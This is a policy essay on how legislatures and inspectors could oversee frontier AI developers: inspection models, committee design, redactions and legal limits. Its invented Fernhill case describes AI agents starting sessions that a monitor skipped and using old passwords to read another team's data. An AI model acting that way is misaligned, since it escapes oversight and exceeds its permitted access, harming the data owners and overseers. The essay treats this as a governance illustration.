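OpenAI's own technical report may answer some of the last three questions correctly, but a senator would have to trust the company's answers. The most useful document to request would be the investigators' private report, which Senate staff could use to judge whether OpenAI's redactions were fair. They would learn much less from it about matters the investigators were never allowed to examine.

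A legislature's formal powers can help it obtain documents. In the United States, a Senate committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, but individual senators cannot, and a company can choose how much of a senator's letter to answer. Knowingly making a false statement to a committee's investigation is a federal crime. The Australian Parliament can also summon witnesses, but it would have great difficulty compelling executives in California to appear or obtaining records held there.

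Committees in both countries can also hear evidence in private, which a company may prefer if its answer involves trade secrets or an unrepaired weakness. Members may learn more this way, but outside experts who might catch a mistake in a public answer would not hear it. If an executive told members that the company had fixed a faulty monitor, they could ask for the logs and a signed statement. Few would know how to read the logs, and they would have nobody to send to the company to check whether the monitor worked.

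## How would an inspectorate and a legislative committee oversee frontier AI developers?

Legislators who question an AI developer would need an inspector to check its answers. The inspector could be a government agency, a private firm with a government licence, or an evaluator working inside the company under contract. Published proposals exist for all three, but most cover what the inspector should see and do in much more detail than what a legislature should receive.

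### Three candidates for the first tier

The case for a government inspectorate draws mainly on bank supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that the law forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff. They could start with informal advice and, if they found serious risks, delay a release or revoke a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that concentrates on testing. It would require developers of any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

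Frontier AI has few enough developers for close supervision to be practical. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, counts three to six American companies at the frontier. It notes that in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Placing 20 people at each of six AI developers would take 120 staff. If each cost $300,000 a year, the annual total would be $36 million, which the developers could pay through fees, as is usual in finance.

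The US testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had told it to halt its public reports while they carried out an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

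Some people think working closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and money. It could also bring pressure to soften findings about companies the President wants to help. A committee should not depend on a body this close to the President unless the law lets that body report to the committee directly.

Congress could instead use its own audit office, the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President alone. A House draft described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the GAO audit the security of model weights. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The GAO could therefore report a problem at a developer but could not order the developer to fix it.

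Licensed private verifiers could probably recruit experts faster than a government. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports their supporters' argument that government agencies understand AI less well than developers do. It objects that the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes would usually let developers choose and pay their verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five private verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports mandatory verification for catastrophic risks, but concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better.

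The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only once there was a market of them that could resist capture, meaning undue influence by the companies under inspection. The government would still make the final decision on whether a developer had met its obligations. This order seems sensible, although a market may not grow until someone hires verifiers.

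Another option is an industry-funded body under government supervision, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026, and that the White House was considering a similar plan soon afterwards. Under this arrangement, developers would not each choose their own inspector, but there are so few developers that two or three could dominate the body.

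Embedded evaluators currently have some of the best expertise. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that they work continuously, report publicly at least every quarter, and have clear ways to escalate concerns. It proposes starting with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the company's models are aligned. However, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessment organisations are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

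Employees who speak to inspectors may also risk retaliation. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October believed they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A statute could make it illegal to punish anyone for speaking to an inspector.

| | Government inspectorate | Licensed private verifier | Embedded evaluator |
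|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access | A statute can compel records and interviews | A statute can require the developer to cooperate | Whatever the contract allows |
| Expertise | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Potentially good, but few firms exist | Good, but confined to a few small groups |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the developer | The developer, donors or the evaluator |
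| Main threat to independence | Political pressure and future jobs in industry | The wish to keep a client | The wish to be invited back |
| Who can remove it | Usually the President or a minister | The client, by switching, or the licensing authority | The developer |

None of the three does well in every respect, but a government could combine them. In one hypothetical design, which nobody has proposed in exactly this form, a government inspectorate has the legal right of access and reports to a legislative committee. It chooses and hires evaluators for particular inspections and pays them from a levy on the largest developers. The evaluators contribute their expertise without needing a developer's goodwill.

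### Who would sit on the committee?

In September 2026, Senators Ben Ray Luján and Ruben Gallego separately asked for a Senate select committee on AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that Luján's committee would hold hearings and coordinate existing committees' work rather than replace them. His letter did not specify the committee's members or detailed jurisdiction. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* favours a single committee for both houses.

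Democrats won both houses in November, but they have not agreed on a committee to oversee frontier AI developers. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents through its members' contacts in industry and government. A caucus cannot subpoena anyone, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to tell it.

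The invented design has a joint committee of 12 members, six from each house, with equal numbers from each party. The committee has ten permanent staff, at least half of whom can read code and system logs. Equal party membership makes it harder for one party to use the committee against a company it dislikes, but it makes deadlock more likely.

Staff would need security clearances for classified material. Members of Congress do not need them. Representative Steve Buyer once proposed requiring them for two House committees after Randy Cunningham, who had sat on both, took bribes (FAS's *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members*). Even a clearance requirement would not exclude someone merely for owning shares in a rival developer, so members and staff would have to sell such shares. Staff would also have to wait two years before working for a developer.

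| When | What the committee receives |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours | Notice of any serious danger, refusal of access or attempt to remove the chief inspector |
| When a finding is complete | The confidential annex |
| Every quarter | Inspection hours and samples, all findings by seriousness, findings open for more than six months, and a list of redactions |

The hours and samples would help committee members interpret a fall in the number of findings, like the one at the NRC. The list of old findings would alert them to warnings that remained unresolved, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank.

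The committee's staff could see raw evidence only when they checked ten randomly chosen files each quarter, when the developer and the inspectorate disagreed about a redaction, or when an inspector formally objected to a report's wording. They would read the files at the inspectorate and take no copies. They could not read users' conversations unless a finding depended on one.

Any four committee members could refer a question to the inspectorate, so the majority could not block an awkward one. Unlike the British Commissioner, the inspectorate would have to reply within 30 days and give reasons if it declined to investigate. A limit of six referrals a year would stop the committee from taking over the inspectorate's programme.

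### Three versions of a report

Several writers have proposed checks on developers' redactions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, under which a company would write its own safety report and decide what to leave out. She recommends that a regulator receive a confidential, unredacted version and that someone adjudicate disputes. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests appointing an independent reviewer with security expertise and putting the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement on record.

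The invented design uses three versions.

| | Full text | Confidential annex | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | The inspectorate and the developer, and committee staff in the three situations above | Committee members and cleared staff | Anyone |
| What it contains | All findings, methods and supporting evidence | Every finding, its cause in outline, and reasons for redactions | Every conclusion, the confidence it supports, and the state of any repair |
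| What it leaves out | Nothing relevant | Code, names of junior staff and instructions that would help an attacker | Also trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses |
| When it is available | When the inspector completes it | The same day | After the repair, or after 90 days at the latest |

All three versions number the findings the same way. If the inspectorate has to remove the third finding from the public summary, readers still see a "3" with a mark and the reason for the removal beside it.

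Each conclusion also needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, a conclusion about a monitoring system could lapse when the developer changes the software that starts its agents.

### An invented case

Suppose a large developer called Fernhill uses thousands of AI agents to write and test code. Another AI system, the monitor, reads the record of each agent's session and alerts staff to forbidden actions. Fernhill has said publicly that it monitors every session.

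In March 2028, an inspector compares the computing logs for February with the monitor's records. The logs show 48,000 sessions, but the monitor read only 46,080. Agents had started the missing 1,920 sessions (4 per cent) themselves. Fernhill's software labelled only sessions that people started, and the monitor skipped anything without a label. In 14 of the missing sessions, agents had used passwords from old files to read another team's data. The inspector also finds a January message in which an engineer warned a manager about the gap.

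| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 March | The inspector tells Fernhill, which stops agents from starting sessions |
| 8 March | The inspectorate sends the committee a short urgent notice |
| 20 March | Fernhill receives the full text, and the committee receives the annex |
| 27 March | The committee asks whether other developers have the same gap |
| 3 April | Fernhill replies and requests three redactions |
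| 10 April | The inspectorate accepts one redaction and rejects two, and Fernhill appeals |
| 24 April | An independent adjudicator rules on the appeal |
| 26 April | The inspectorate answers the committee: one of four other developers has the gap |
| 1 May | Inspectors test Fernhill's repair |
| 8 May | The inspectorate publishes the summary with Fernhill's reply |

In its reply, Fernhill accepts that the gap existed but says staff had authorised five of the 14 sessions. It produces written approval for two, so the inspector reduces the number to 12. Fernhill's claim about the other three appears in its reply, but the inspector does not change the text on that point.

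Fernhill wants to remove the explanation of the label, the number of sessions and the engineer's warning. The inspectorate agrees to remove the explanation, because an intruder could use it to avoid the monitor. Fernhill argues that the number of sessions would show rivals how heavily it relies on agents, and that the warning was part of a private internal discussion. The adjudicator lets Fernhill remove the number but keeps the percentage. The adjudicator also keeps the warning, without the engineer's name, because publishing it would not help a rival or a thief.

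To test the repair, inspectors have agents start 200 harmless sessions, each containing one forbidden action. The monitor reads all 200 but raises an alert in only 184. Fernhill has therefore closed the original gap, but its monitor still misses 8 per cent of the forbidden actions in the test. The inspectorate records this as a new finding. The public summary of the first one reads:

> Finding 1 (closed). In February 2028, Fernhill's monitor missed 4 per cent of its agents' sessions. In 12 of these, agents read data without permission. An employee had warned a manager in January. [Two sentences removed: security.] Fernhill fixed the gap by 1 May.

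### Where each design would stall

If only one kind of inspector existed, the same finding could face different problems. The private verifier in this comparison works under the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Stage | Government inspectorate alone | Licensed private verifier | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the gap | Staff may not think to compare the two records | The next assessment may be months away | Quick, if the contract covers the computing logs |
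| Reading the January warning | The inspector can compel Fernhill to produce it | Fernhill may argue that it is not "reasonably necessary" | Fernhill may refuse to show it or confirm it |
| Telling the committee | Depends on whether the law requires it | Not required unless an emergency order follows | No duty |
| Settling the redactions | A senior official may hold back the whole report | A federal official decides, if another official objects | Fernhill decides, within the contract |
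| Correcting the fault | The government can order it, if it has the power | The verifier judges the repair and officials can impose penalties | The evaluator can only recommend it |

The combined design could also stall. Fernhill might ask a court to block publication, and the judge could take months to rule. But the committee would already have the annex, so the lawsuit would delay only the public version.

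### How a developer differs from an intelligence agency

Congress creates intelligence agencies and controls their funding. It has no such control over a private company, which can sue the government or move some of its work abroad. But officials can fine a developer, and it can lose customers and investors. A government also has less reason to hide a company's mistakes than its own, unless it depends on that company's models.

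Trade secrets also differ from classified information because they belong to the company rather than the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a government that publishes data it promised to keep secret may owe compensation. A law on AI inspections should specify in advance what the inspectorate may publish, so that no company can claim that officials broke a promise. It could also end the protection of most material after three years, since a training method will probably have lost much of its commercial value by then. Classified information may need longer protection because revealing an informant's name may remain dangerous for decades.

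An American inspector has no automatic right to enter a data centre in another country. The law could require any developer that sells models in the United States to produce its records, wherever it keeps them, but physical inspections abroad would need the host government's permission. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests following nuclear safety and banking, where international bodies set or check common standards and national supervisors carry out most of the supervision. Joint inspections would save developers from answering the same questions several times, but would give foreign officials access to the developers' secrets.

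### Constitutional limits on American inspections

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An inspector normally needs a warrant or the owner's consent, but the Supreme Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that dismantle vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

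- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The law tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how narrow the exception is. The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck down the rule because hotel owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced a penalty. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car junkyards.

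A law that let inspectors enter and search an AI developer's offices at any time would be risky, even though nuclear inspectors have a similar right. Nuclear operators need a federal licence, and the government has regulated their industry closely from the start. AI development has no comparable history of regulation, so courts might refuse to add it to the list of closely regulated industries.

A more cautious law could still give inspectors most of what they need. They would send the company a written demand, and the company would have a few days to object before a judge, but would have to preserve the records until then. In *Patel*, the Court accepted that police who suspected tampering could guard a register until a hearing. For surprise visits, inspectors could obtain a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Court said officials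 need only show that they had chosen the business under a neutral general plan. Under Wills's proposal, companies would accept inspection in return for permission to train large models. That might also help, though a court could ask how voluntary their agreement was.

These Fourth Amendment limits could also apply to private verifiers. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests. A verifier who demanded records under a federal law might likewise count as acting for the government. Embedded evaluators do not usually raise the problem, because the company has invited them in.

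### Objections to the design

Leaks by legislators are a particular worry because the Constitution protects what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be made to answer for this in court. A committee could remove a member who leaked, but only after the damage was done. Keeping code and methods of attack out of the annex would be a better protection. A leak would then embarrass a developer more than it would help a thief, though it could still reveal an unreleased product.

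**Capture.** *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that close supervision tends to make capture worse, because supervisors have wide discretion, work in secret and spend years among the people they oversee. It quotes Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors between companies at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining one, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The committee's question about other developers led to one of these cross-company examinations. A committee could also notice that one team of inspectors never reported anything serious. But developers also lobby legislators, so the committee could be captured too.

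Luján himself says that AI is advancing faster than Congress can consistently evaluate with the technical expertise it has. The committee's staff would do most of the technical reading, but many useful questions are not technical. Bank supervisors, for instance, ask managers, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A legislator could ask Fernhill's manager the same question about the January warning without knowing how the monitor works.

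False reassurance is probably the most serious objection, because better access does not remove it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. The public might trust an official report more than the science justifies, so the summary should state what inspectors did not test and should never call a model "safe". Inspectors can still find some important faults without any advance in the science, such as Fernhill's, which came to light when someone compared two lists.

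Smaller firms might struggle to pay for audits and tests. Khan warns that these could become a costly barrier just as a start-up reaches the frontier, depending on where the law sets the threshold and who pays. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. A Lawfare article suggests combining measures such as computing power, revenue and research spending to avoid shutting out new companies. A levy that rose with a company's spending would also help. However, dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, so a threshold that spares small firms today may miss a serious risk in a few years.

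Officials could also misuse their access. According to another Lawfare article, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. They may have had good security reasons for imposing them. But an official with an inspector's knowledge would have more power in such talks, and could use it to punish a critic or favour a rival. The law should restrict inspection records to safety purposes, require officials to send the committee their reasons for any order within three days, and let the company appeal to a court. These rules would not stop every abuse, but they would make abuses harder to hide from the opposition party.

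### Alternatives to a two-tier system

Some people would rather rely on public research than on confidential inspections. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. They would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results, so many experts could look for mistakes and no single official could suppress the work. This approach would suit most questions about released models. But the institutes could not safely publish an unrepaired weakness in a developer's security, and they would still need a right to see internal systems like Fernhill's monitor. A government could fund the institutes and keep confidential inspection for whatever they could not safely publish.

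Others would give the job to a strong regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, want a Department of Artificial Intelligence as well as a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A regulator working without a special committee could act faster, share secrets with fewer people and avoid some political interference. But outsiders may not notice if it stops doing its job. Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISSI no longer published its reports. A committee with a legal right to those reports could have kept reading them.

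Supporters of liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory insurance, because insurers who risk their own capital have a reason to judge the danger accurately. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to a fire insurer founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Liability also compensates victims, and courts can force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary evaluator would not see.

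However, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risks, partly because they lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. It suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the law that limits and pools nuclear operators' liability. If taxpayers covered the largest losses, insurers would have less reason to prevent them. Liability would also have done little about Fernhill's monitor, since nobody outside the company had yet suffered harm they could sue over. An insurer that read the inspectorate's summary, though, could raise Fernhill's premium until its monitor caught more of the forbidden actions.
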